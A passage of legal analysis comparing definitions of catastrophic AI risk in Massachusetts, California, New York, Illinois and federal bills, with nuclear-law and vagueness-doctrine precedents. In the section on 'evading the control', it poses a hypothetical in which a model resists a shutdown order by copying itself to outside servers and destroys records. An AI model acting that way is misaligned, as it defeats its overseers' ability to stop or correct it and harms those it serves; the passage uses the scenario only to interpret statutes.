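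S.37 does fairly well on the first two questions. The Legislature would have chosen the policy, which is to prevent extremely severe harms to public safety, and the three listed harms give the attorney general a basis for comparison. The safeguards are weaker, because S.37 requires no hearing, publication or written reasons, and leaves judicial review as the main safeguard. A court would probably still have upheld the delegation, if only because it could have read the power narrowly.

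Massachusetts's consumer protection law already lets the attorney general issue regulations defining unfair and deceptive practices and sue over violations. In *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General* (1999), the Supreme Judicial Court upheld the use of that power to regulate handgun safety. But an official has to issue regulations in advance, after giving the public a chance to respond.

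The state's assault weapons ban is a closer parallel. It covered named firearms and "copies or duplicates" of them, but for years dealers sold modified versions of the named rifles. In July 2016 Maura Healey, then attorney general and now governor, issued an enforcement notice with two tests for identifying a copy, one based on the guns' internal parts and the other on whether their receivers were interchangeable. She did so without a rulemaking, and dealers objected that the notice outlawed guns the state had long tolerated. The notice did not apply to guns obtained before it was issued. In 2024 the Legislature put similar tests into the statute.

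Healey avoided the problem of retroactive enforcement, which the US Supreme Court had addressed in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had applied a stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity to several programs that aired before it adopted the policy. The Court set aside the commission's orders because the broadcasters had not had fair notice of the policy.

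A developer sued in July over a test it had skipped before March would have made the same argument. The attorney general could have answered that the commission had reversed its own earlier policy, whereas S.37 gave developers notice that its list was incomplete. The attorney general could have added that developers didn't need an official announcement to see that hundreds of deaths in a stadium are comparable to mass casualties. That answer is persuasive for the stadium, but much less so for a harm that is only debatably comparable, such as a radiological bomb that closes a port and kills nobody.

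### A precedent from nuclear law

American nuclear law has relied on an official determination of severity since 1966. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, has special rules for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". After such an event, a plant operator must give up several defenses, including the argument that it was not at fault, so its neighbors can recover their losses more easily. For commercial plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether an accident qualifies.

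Under the statute, the release of radioactive material or the radiation beyond the site must be "substantial", and the event must have caused, or be likely to cause, "substantial damages" to people or property there. Those words are no more precise than "comparable severity". But Congress required the regulator to put its criteria in writing and barred every court from reviewing the determination.

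The NRC's criteria consist mostly of numbers. Under 10 CFR 140.84, a release is substantial if anyone offsite received, or could have received, a radiation dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body, with separate limits for particular organs. It is also substantial if radioactive contamination above set levels covers at least 100 square meters of offsite property. Only if an event passes that test does the NRC turn to 10 CFR 140.85, under which any one of these findings makes the damage substantial:

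- five or more people offsite die or enter hospital within 30 days with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material;
- one person offsite suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone offsite together suffers at least $5 million;
- at least 50 people offsite suffer $5,000 or more of damage each, and the total is at least $1 million.

The NRC applied these criteria to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 and more than 100,000 people left the area. According to official estimates, people in the region received an average dose of about 1 millirem, and the highest possible dose at the site boundary was below 100 millirem. The whole-body threshold is 20,000 millirem, at least 200 times that highest dose. In 1980 the NRC determined that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

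The accident did not meet the radiation test, so the amount of damage could not change the result. The reactor cleanup cost about $1 billion, but that damage was onsite and would not have counted anyway. In 1981 neighbors settled a class action for $25 million, including $20 million for economic losses. A settlement is not a finding of damage, but the $20 million was four times the regulation's $5 million threshold for total damage. People could still sue after the NRC's decision, but without the special rules.

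Written criteria made a vague standard predictable, since anyone who knew the doses could have worked out what the NRC would decide. They also had the same weakness as a numeric definition. The most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant did not qualify, because its main effects on the public were fear, evacuation and lost business. An attorney general who issued similar criteria under S.37 would have given developers more certainty, but would have lost some of the flexibility that a catch-all clause is meant to provide.

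The NRC also makes its decision after an accident, and that decision affects how victims obtain compensation, not whether the operator broke a safety rule. A determination made after the fact is much easier to defend there than under S.37, where it would have helped define what a developer should have done beforehand. S.37 lacks both the NRC's duty to write criteria and the bar on judicial review, so developers would have had less warning than nuclear operators but more opportunity to appeal. Requiring the attorney general to publish criteria before enforcing the clause would have removed much of the fair-notice problem.

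### What became of the bill

Finegold's summary of S.37 on the Massachusetts Legislature's website mentions the attorney general's power to sue and to receive safety protocols, but not the power to decide which harms are comparable. The bill's first committee, on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity, removed that power in October 2025 when it replaced S.37 with S.2630, also titled *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). S.2630 follows California's SB 53 and has a closed list of harms.

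S.2630 gives the attorney general a much weaker role in definitions. Each year the attorney general would recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which models and companies the law covers. "Catastrophic risk" is not among them, and only the Legislature could act on the recommendations. The attorney general's recommendations would have to take into account how easily a company could tell in advance whether it was covered. S.37 did not require the attorney general to consider this when determining whether a harm was comparable.

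The new draft went to the Senate Ways and Means committee. A revised version became part of a $575 million economic development bill, which the Senate passed just after midnight on July 24, 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The text from the Massachusetts Legislature keeps the list closed but would require large developers to commission independent evaluations of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The attorney general would also explore licensing evaluators to assess how well models meet best practices for preventing "other harms that do not meet the definition of catastrophic risk". The Senate thus left harms outside the list for study and did not extend the developers' duties to them.

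The public dispute has been about the evaluations. Anthropic supports the Senate's proposal, while OpenAI argues that frequent reviews would delay useful cybersecurity models and prefers a uniform standard based on Illinois law (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Healey did not include the AI rules in her own economic development proposal.

The House passed its version of the bill on July 8 without any rules for frontier AI. Neither chamber's version contains a catch-all clause. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30 and had not agreed by December 3. The bill will expire if it does not reach the governor by January 5, 2027. In November, the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect the Legislature to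 finish all 13 bills then outstanding, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026).

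## The laws that left the clause out: California SB 53, New York, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER bill

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have no catch-all clause, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. The closed list that the Massachusetts committee adopted in October 2025 came from California's law, SB 53. Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would apply a modified version nationwide.

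### The shared definition

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. In the statutory text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does any of the following:

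- (A) gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- (C) evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition keeps SB 1047's exclusions for publicly available information and combinations with other software, slightly reworded, and adds one for lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

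Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 puts its casualty and dollar thresholds before the list, and they apply to every item. The radiological bomb that closed a port but killed nobody would therefore count under SB 53 if a model had given expert help and the property damage exceeded $1 billion. The list itself describes only what the model does, so whether a large enough loss of life or property counts depends on how it came about.

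### How the other texts differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, was closer to SB 1047. It used the term "critical harm" for at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, whether or not they resulted from a single incident. It listed only two causes: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

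New York's crime provision was broader than California's, which names four crimes. If a model deliberately set fire to a refinery without human direction, the arson could have counted in New York. In California, a fire that hurt nobody would count only if the model had also carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act in December 2025 in return for substantial changes. Her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In March 2026 she signed the resulting amendments, which lowered the casualty threshold to California's figure, narrowed the crime item and added the item on evading control. The two states now use the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

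Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's thresholds, three items and exclusions. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring large developers to commission a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

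Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the stand-alone bill is drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's figures but adds "cyber weapon", which it does not define, to the weapons item. It also replaces that item's test of whether the model's assistance was expert-level with a test of whether the assistance was publicly available.

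By adding cyber weapons, the FRONTIER Act would partly fill a gap in the state laws. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so item (B) does not cover malware that a model writes under a criminal's close direction. The FRONTIER Act would cover at least some of those cases.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

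### Whether anyone gave a reason

Staff of the Assembly privacy committee analyzed SB 53 twice in 2025 and neither time explained why the bill lacked SB 1047's catch-all clause. The first analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), was for a July hearing. The July draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and already had a closed list of four "dangerous capabilities", one of which was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The staff wrote that the high threshold captured "only the most dire situations", which explains the figures but not why the clause was missing.

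The staff also connected the list to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by the experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. The report urged legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. According to the staff, each listed capability would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. The staff used this reasoning only to justify the items on the list, and the passages they quoted from the report do not discuss catch-all clauses. Someone could also use it to defend a closed list, since a general clause might cover harms that are just as easy to cause with older technology.

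The second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and prepared for a September 11 hearing, lists changes that legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns, including "narrowing and refining various definitions" and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes cannot explain why the clause is missing, because the July draft did not have one either. The analysis quotes a statement in which Wiener described the incidents that developers must report as "carefully defined" but did not discuss the list of catastrophic risks.

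Hochul complained that New York's 2025 bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the bill already had a closed list, so she cannot have meant a catch-all clause.

The closed list did not satisfy SB 53's critics either. CalChamber and two technology trade groups told the Assembly committee that the whistleblower section still needed a "brightline threshold". They called the phrase "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety" subjective, although the danger had to result from a catastrophic risk as the bill defined it.

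### "Evading the control" of a developer or user

Item (C) is the broadest on the list because it does not require a weapon, a crime or a culpable state of mind, and it does not limit the kind of damage that follows. Suppose a company orders the model managing its payments to shut down, but the model copies itself to outside servers and its activity there destroys $2 billion worth of records. The state would only have to show that the incident involved a model evading control and that the loss exceeded the threshold.

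Item (C) thus partly serves the purpose of a catch-all clause, though neither committee analysis presents it as a replacement for one. Unlike SB 1047's clause, item (C) names a cause and defines severity with numerical thresholds.

Its limits depend on the word "evading", which none of these laws defines. In ordinary speech, evading control means escaping it or getting around it. A model that makes a mistake while following instructions does neither, so the hospital malfunction that was a close case under SB 1047 would probably fall outside SB 53. A model that helps an attacker as requested has not evaded its user's control either. If the attacker had to trick the model into ignoring its safety training, the state could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, and the developer would reply that the attacker did.

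The rest of the statute supports a fairly narrow reading of "evading". SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or bodily injury. Courts usually presume that different words in the same statute have different meanings. "Loss of control" could describe a malfunction or a theft of the model, while "evading" suggests that the model itself escapes control.

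This reporting duty also covers some harms that the main definition leaves out. A loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident, even though one injury is far below the threshold of 50. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. But a reporting duty applies only after an incident, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer must plan for.

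### Official reviews

A legislature that uses a closed list can add to it later. All four texts provide for regular official reviews, but the reviews differ in what they may cover.

| Text | Reviewer and timing | What the review may change or recommend changing | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | Definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | Legislature |
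| New York RAISE Act, as amended | An office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | Any part of the act | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, yearly from 2029 | Any part of the act | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at least every two years | Thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending | The under secretary, who can only raise them |

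California's review concerns which companies and models the law covers. The experts' report called for ways to update numerical thresholds and "to change the metrics altogether", and the committee's staff quoted that advice when discussing who must comply. The July draft let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. Neither version provided for an official to review the list of catastrophic risks.

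New York and Illinois come closer to a substitute for a catch-all clause, because their agencies may recommend any update to the law, including a new item on the list. A newly recognized danger would still stay outside the definition until the legislature acted. The advantage is that developers could read the new item before they had to comply with it.

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's office may also adopt rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote "safety and transparency". A rule that added a fourth item to the definition of catastrophic risk would probably be invalid, because an agency cannot rewrite a definition the legislature enacted. A rule requiring developers to disclose information about some other danger would be more likely to be valid. It would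 inform the public about the danger without requiring developers to reduce it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power or revenue, which would release companies from the law, but not lower them if smaller models became more dangerous. California's committee staff pointed to that possibility when they noted that training is becoming more efficient. The under secretary would also write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. Those requirements could change how a developer handles catastrophic risk, but the bill would not let the under secretary change what the term covers.

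### How a court treats a harm outside a closed list

If a model contributed to a disaster that no item on the list covers, a court would very probably hold that the disaster was not a catastrophic risk, however many people died. All these texts define the term using the word "means". In *Burgess v. United States* (2008), the US Supreme Court repeated the general rule that a definition using "means" excludes any meaning it does not state. Massachusetts S.37 left more room for argument because it introduced its list with "including".

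Courts generally follow this rule even when the gap looks like an oversight. In *Iselin v. United States* (1926), the government tried to tax a woman who had sold tickets to her private opera box. The statute taxed several kinds of ticket sale, but not hers. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the government wanted the Court to enlarge the statute, and that "to supply omissions transcends the judicial function". California law likewise instructs judges not to insert what a statute omits.

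Lawyers often also invoke the canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, under which naming some things implies the exclusion of others. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the canon applies only where it is fair to suppose that Congress considered the unnamed possibility and rejected it. A developer relying on SB 53 would hardly need the canon, because the word "means" already makes the list exhaustive.

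Without a catch-all clause, lawyers would argue mainly about the listed items. SB 53, for example, does not define "cyberattack". If a model crashed a hospital network by flooding it with legitimate requests, the attorney general would call that a cyberattack and the developer would call it a malfunction. A closed list still narrows the dispute, because the two sides would be arguing about the meaning of a fairly familiar word instead of comparing the severity of different kinds of disasters.

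A developer can still be responsible for harms outside the list. New York's act expressly preserves duties under other law, so victims could still sue for negligence. A developer can also choose to address other harms in its published framework, but it is less clear whether the state could penalize it for breaking those promises. SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, but it defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

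### How much the omission proves

A developer might also point out that California's legislators approved a catch-all clause in SB 1047 and left it out of SB 53 a year later. This argument would be strong if they had removed the clause from SB 53 itself. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeals court said that if legislators rejected a provision that was in a bill as introduced, that is "most persuasive" evidence that the final act does not include it.

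SB 53 was a separate bill from SB 1047, and there is no record of legislators voting to remove a catch-all clause from SB 53. The California Supreme Court wrote in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of legislative intent. SB 1047 is an unusual case because the Legislature passed it before Newsom vetoed it. The vote is, if anything, evidence that legislators accepted the catch-all clause in 2024. Newsom's veto message did not mention the clause.

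The two definitions are also structured differently. SB 1047 listed harms, so its drafters could end the list with other harms of comparable severity. SB 53 sets the severity first and then lists things a model might do. A catch-all clause at the end of that list would have covered other conduct by a model, and the words "comparable severity" would have added little. SB 53's drafters may have considered such a clause and rejected it, or never thought of it.

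The omission could still matter if a court found "evading the control" ambiguous. A developer could argue that legislators who had recently approved a general clause would have written another if they had wanted item (C) to cover every unexpected disaster. A judge might accept that as modest support for a narrow reading. The argument would carry even less weight in New York and Illinois, where legislators adopted California's definition and had no vetoed clause of their own.

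### A liability shield reverses the effect

A broader definition gives developers more duties under all of these laws. Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would by contrast use its definition of "critical harm" to protect developers from liability. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A developer could also qualify in other ways, such as by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

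The definition closely resembles New York's 2025 text. It covers at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. The list is closed, so a careless developer that met the conditions could be sued if such conduct killed 99 people but not if it killed 100.

Suppose the drone attack on a stadium kills 150 people. Ordinary explosives are not a listed weapon, and humans directed the attack, so it is not a critical harm under SB 3444. The families could still sue the developer for negligence. If the bill ended with SB 1047's catch-all clause, the developer could argue that the attack was of comparable severity and claim immunity.

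The two sides would swap their usual arguments. The developer would argue that the clause covers any harm that is severe enough, and the families would invoke *ejusdem generis* to limit it to harms like those listed. Courts in Illinois and elsewhere often read statutes narrowly when they take away a common-law right to sue, which would also help the families. SB 1047, by contrast, was to be interpreted liberally to serve its purposes. The same clause could therefore cover fewer harms in a liability shield than in a safety law.

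One difference between SB 3444 and New York's 2025 text already has this reversed effect. New York's crime item required at least gross negligence, while SB 3444's also includes crimes of ordinary negligence. The broader wording would have given developers more harms to guard against in New York, but in SB 3444 it gives them immunity for more of the harms their models cause.

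## The Armed Career Criminal Act: a catch-all clause struck down as too vague

Besides disputing what a catch-all clause covers, a developer could ask a court to strike it down as void for vagueness. The best precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down the catch-all clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act, a federal sentencing law. The Court had interpreted that clause four times between 2007 and 2011 before holding it unconstitutional.

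Federal law bars felons from possessing guns, and at the time of these cases the usual maximum sentence was ten years. The Act raised the sentence to between 15 years and life for felons with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug crime. Violent felonies included any crime with physical force as an element. They also included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". This last category is defined by how dangerous a crime is, much as the clause in SB 1047 is defined by how severe a harm is.

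In 1990 the Court had decided that judges applying the Act should look at the legal definition of the earlier crime and ignore what the offender actually did. Lawyers call this the categorical approach. It spared judges from reconstructing old events, which could be impossible when a guilty plea left no record of the facts. But under the catch-all clause, it meant judges had to estimate how dangerous a type of crime was in general.

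### From degree of danger to likeness in kind

The defendant in *James v. United States* (2007) had a Florida conviction for attempted burglary of a home. His lawyers relied on *ejusdem generis*, arguing that an attempt was different in kind because the listed crimes were all completed crimes. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a 5–4 majority, replied that the list already included some attempts, since a failed bombing would still involve explosives. He thought the most relevant feature the four crimes shared was a significant risk of injury, or of a confrontation that could lead to injury.

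Alito then compared attempted burglary with the closest crime on the list, completed burglary. He reasoned that the danger in a burglary comes from the burglar meeting someone, which can happen just as easily before he gets inside. Attempts that end in a conviction might even be more dangerous than completed burglaries, since they often failed because someone interrupted them. Attempted burglary therefore counted as a violent felony.

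Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have set the threshold at the least dangerous listed crime, which he took to be burglary. He thought attempted burglary was less dangerous than burglary itself. He also pointed out that Alito's comparison did not help with crimes that had no close counterpart on the list, such as drunk driving.

The following year, in *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Court considered whether felony drunk driving was a violent felony. Larry Begay, who had threatened his aunt and sister with a rifle, had twelve convictions for drunk driving, and New Mexico treats the fourth and any later offense as felonies. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted for the sake of argument that drunk driving was dangerous enough to fall under the clause, noting that alcohol-related crashes had killed more than 17,000 people in 2006. But he held that it was not a violent felony, because an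 unlisted crime had to resemble the listed ones "in kind as well as in degree of risk posed".

Breyer read the clause as covering only crimes similar to the listed examples in both severity and kind, although its words mention only risk. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, later described his reasoning as "a straightforward *ejusdem generis* analysis" (2010). He argued mainly that Congress would not have needed examples if it had wanted to cover every dangerous crime, a point the Court made again in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). A broad reading would also have made the Act's separate item on crimes of force largely redundant. The legislative history also supported his reading, since Congress had rejected a broader proposal and a House report had referred to "similar crimes".

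The government could have answered that the examples were there to show how much danger was enough. Breyer thought they were too unclear for that to be their only purpose. This part of his argument would be weaker against SB 1047, because its $500 million figure does show how severe a harm must be. The bill's listed harms would therefore have a use even if the catch-all clause were read to require only comparable severity.

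Breyer defined likeness in kind as "purposeful, 'violent,' and 'aggressive' conduct". He derived this test from the Act's purpose, which he took to be identifying people who might deliberately shoot someone. He warned that without such a limit, the 15-year minimum sentence could apply to reckless polluters or to seamen whose inattention caused an accident.

Scalia agreed that Begay should win but argued that only the severity of the risk mattered. In his reading, the word "otherwise" connects the listed and unlisted crimes only through the words that follow it, so they "need not be similar in any other way". If an intentional crime and a negligent one each carry a 50% risk of death, he wrote, nobody would call only the first risk serious. He could not tell whether one instance of drunk driving was more dangerous than one burglary, so he applied the rule of lenity and resolved the doubt in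 Begay's favor. Alito and two other justices dissented because they found the danger of drunk driving plainly serious. Begay won 6–3, with five votes for Breyer's test.

A developer could use *Begay* to argue that SB 1047's catch-all clause covers only deliberate or criminal conduct, which would exclude the hospital malfunction. But Breyer based his test on the purpose of the Armed Career Criminal Act, which was to identify criminals likely to misuse a gun. A court that applied the same method to a safety law would start from the purpose of preventing disasters, and whether anyone intended the harm matters much less for that purpose.

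### Why the test did not last

The next case, *Chambers v. United States* (2009), concerned Deondery Chambers, who had failed four times to report for weekend jail terms, a felony in Illinois. Breyer observed that failing to report was far from purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct, but he relied mainly on a Sentencing Commission study. It identified 160 federal cases over two years in which offenders failed to report or return to custody. None involved violence, although five of the offenders were armed.

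All nine justices agreed that the crime did not count. Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote separately that the clause was "nearly impossible to apply consistently". He urged Congress to replace it with "a specific list of expressly defined crimes".

Marcus Sykes had fled from the police in Indiana, driving on the wrong side of the road and through yards with people in them before he hit a house. Under the categorical approach, the Court had to ignore those facts and assess the danger of Indiana's crime of fleeing by car, which also covered drivers who merely failed to stop promptly. In *Sykes v. United States* (2011), Justice Anthony Kennedy compared about 4 injuries to officers or bystanders per 100 police chases with 3.2 injuries per 100 burglaries and 3.3 per 100 arsons. The Court held 6–3 that the crime counted as a violent felony.

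Sykes's lawyers had argued that fleeing was not purposeful, violent and aggressive in the way *Begay* required. Kennedy replied that this phrase had "no precise textual link" to the clause and that a crime's level of risk generally determines whether it qualifies. He limited *Begay*'s test to crimes resembling those of strict liability, negligence or recklessness. Scalia wrote in dissent that all eleven federal appeals courts that had addressed *Begay* had read it more broadly. Within three years of *Begay*, the Court had largely returned to judging crimes by how severe the risk was, without also considering what kind of crime they were.

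*Begay*'s test came from the judges' view of the Act's purpose, so a later majority that saw the purpose differently, or cared more about the wording, had little reason to keep it. The test also fit the Act's listed crimes poorly, since someone can commit an explosives offense through recklessness and most burglars try to avoid meeting anybody. Even a better test would have left judges to imagine what a typical offender does.

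The statistics did not make the results more predictable. Scalia noted that the agency behind the arson figure had also published a report suggesting about one injury per 100 arsons, and that figures on police chases might overrepresent the most dangerous chases. He also doubted that ordinary citizens could be expected to know any of these studies. Kennedy maintained that the clause stated "an intelligible principle" that people could follow. Scalia, who had first suggested in *James* that the clause was void for vagueness, now said so without qualification.

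### The two uncertainties in *Johnson*

Four years later, Scalia won a majority for his view in the case of Samuel Johnson, who had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The FBI had investigated Johnson over his part in a white-supremacist group that it suspected of planning terrorism. One of his earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun in Minnesota, and the lawyers first argued about whether that crime was a violent felony. The Court then ordered a second argument on whether the clause was constitutional, and Scalia, writing for six justices, held that the clause was unconstitutional.

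The vagueness doctrine comes from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment extends to the states. The Court applies the doctrine's two requirements, fair notice and protection against arbitrary enforcement, to laws that set sentences as well as laws that define crimes.

Scalia found two sources of uncertainty in the clause. The first was how to estimate the risk a crime posed. A judge had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and then imagine how it would unfold. Witness tampering, for example, might ordinarily mean a bribe or a threat. In *James*, Alito had imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent encounter, while Scalia had imagined the occupant shouting "Who's there?" and the burglar running away. The clause gave judges no reliable way to choose between these accounts.

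The second uncertainty was how much risk was enough. The listed crimes were supposed to set the standard, but judges had to imagine the typical version of those too. A typical burglar might enter an occupied home at night or an empty one by day, and a typical extortionist might threaten violence in person or send a letter about an embarrassing secret. Scalia accepted that either uncertainty alone might have been tolerable, but held that the two together made the clause too vague.

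The Court treated its own record as further evidence that the clause was too vague. It had needed a different test in nearly every case, and the lower courts disagreed even about which factors to consider. Some judged a criminal conspiracy only by the danger of the agreement itself, while others considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out.

The government argued that some crimes were obviously dangerous enough to qualify. Scalia replied that the Court had struck down vague laws before, even when some conduct clearly violated them. In 1921 it struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have violated it.

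The government also warned that dozens of other laws used phrases like "substantial risk". Scalia answered that the Court did not generally doubt laws that apply "a qualitative standard" to "real-world conduct". Quoting a 1913 opinion, he accepted that the law often makes "a man's fate" depend on judging a matter of degree correctly. The catch-all clause was different because judges had to apply its standard to an imaginary crime.

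He also said that almost none of the other laws attached their standard to "a confusing list of examples", a second difference that could matter more to the AI bills. He repeated his illustration from *James*, in which the phrase "shades of red" is clear by itself but not after a list that includes light pink and navy blue. SB 1047's list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by a model is also rather mixed.

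### Alito's dissent

Kennedy and Thomas thought the clause was constitutional but did not cover possession of a shotgun, so Johnson won 8–1. Only Alito would have upheld the sentence. He stressed that the Court had rejected the vagueness argument twice in eight years, and that disagreement among judges about a law's meaning is normal and does not make the law void.

He mainly argued that the Court should have interpreted the clause in a way that saved it. Judges could have asked whether the offender's actual conduct was dangerous. He argued that the Act's wording allowed this because the item on force refers to an "element" of the crime, while the catch-all clause refers to "conduct". He compared two hypothetical crimes, one that leads to injury in 10% of cases and another in 90%. Under the categorical approach, a dangerous instance of the first might not count, while a harmless instance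 of the second would.

Alito also relied on a rule that, outside free-speech cases, a law is void for vagueness only if it is vague in all its applications. The majority dismissed this rule as a tautology. Finally, he thought Johnson's crime qualified either way, since Johnson had the shotgun with him while selling drugs in a public parking lot.

The majority refused to abandon the categorical approach, partly because the government had not asked it to. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) asked in its headline whether that approach was "the real problem". Alito observed that the majority had nearly conceded that the clause would be valid if judges applied it to real conduct. For a law that is not about old convictions, this is probably the most important point in the case.

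### Similar clauses after *Johnson*

In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Court considered the same words in the federal Sentencing Guidelines. It held that defendants could not challenge them for vagueness, because the guidelines are only advisory.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down, 5–4, a definition of "crime of violence" that the government had used to order a man's deportation after two burglary convictions. The definition again required judges to estimate the risk in an ordinary case. The government had argued that it was clearer than the clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act because no list of examples came before it. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the list in that Act had not caused the vagueness, only failed to cure it. Her answer weakens any argument that SB 1047's clause would be void merely because the list before it is mixed.

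In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court considered a nearly identical definition in a law on using guns during crimes. The government changed its approach and asked the Court to judge what the defendants had actually done, much as Alito had proposed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for another 5–4 majority, held that the statute's wording did not permit this, and the Court struck down the definition as too vague.

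### The looser test for civil and business laws

Courts usually demand less precision from laws that regulate business and carry civil penalties. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A village in Illinois required shops to have a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, with fines of up to $500 for violations. A shop that sold music records, pipes and rolling papers sued before the village enforced the ordinance against it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance without dissent.

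The Court explained that the Constitution tolerates more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. The test is less strict for economic regulation because it tends to cover a narrower subject, and because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant law, and may be able to ask an official what it means. Laws with civil penalties can be vaguer than those with criminal penalties because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A law is also more likely to survive if it requires that the violator acted knowingly, while the test is stricter if the law threatens free speech. A business that challenges a whole law before anyone enforces it must normally show that the law is vague in all its applications, though *Johnson* has made the force of that rule less certain.

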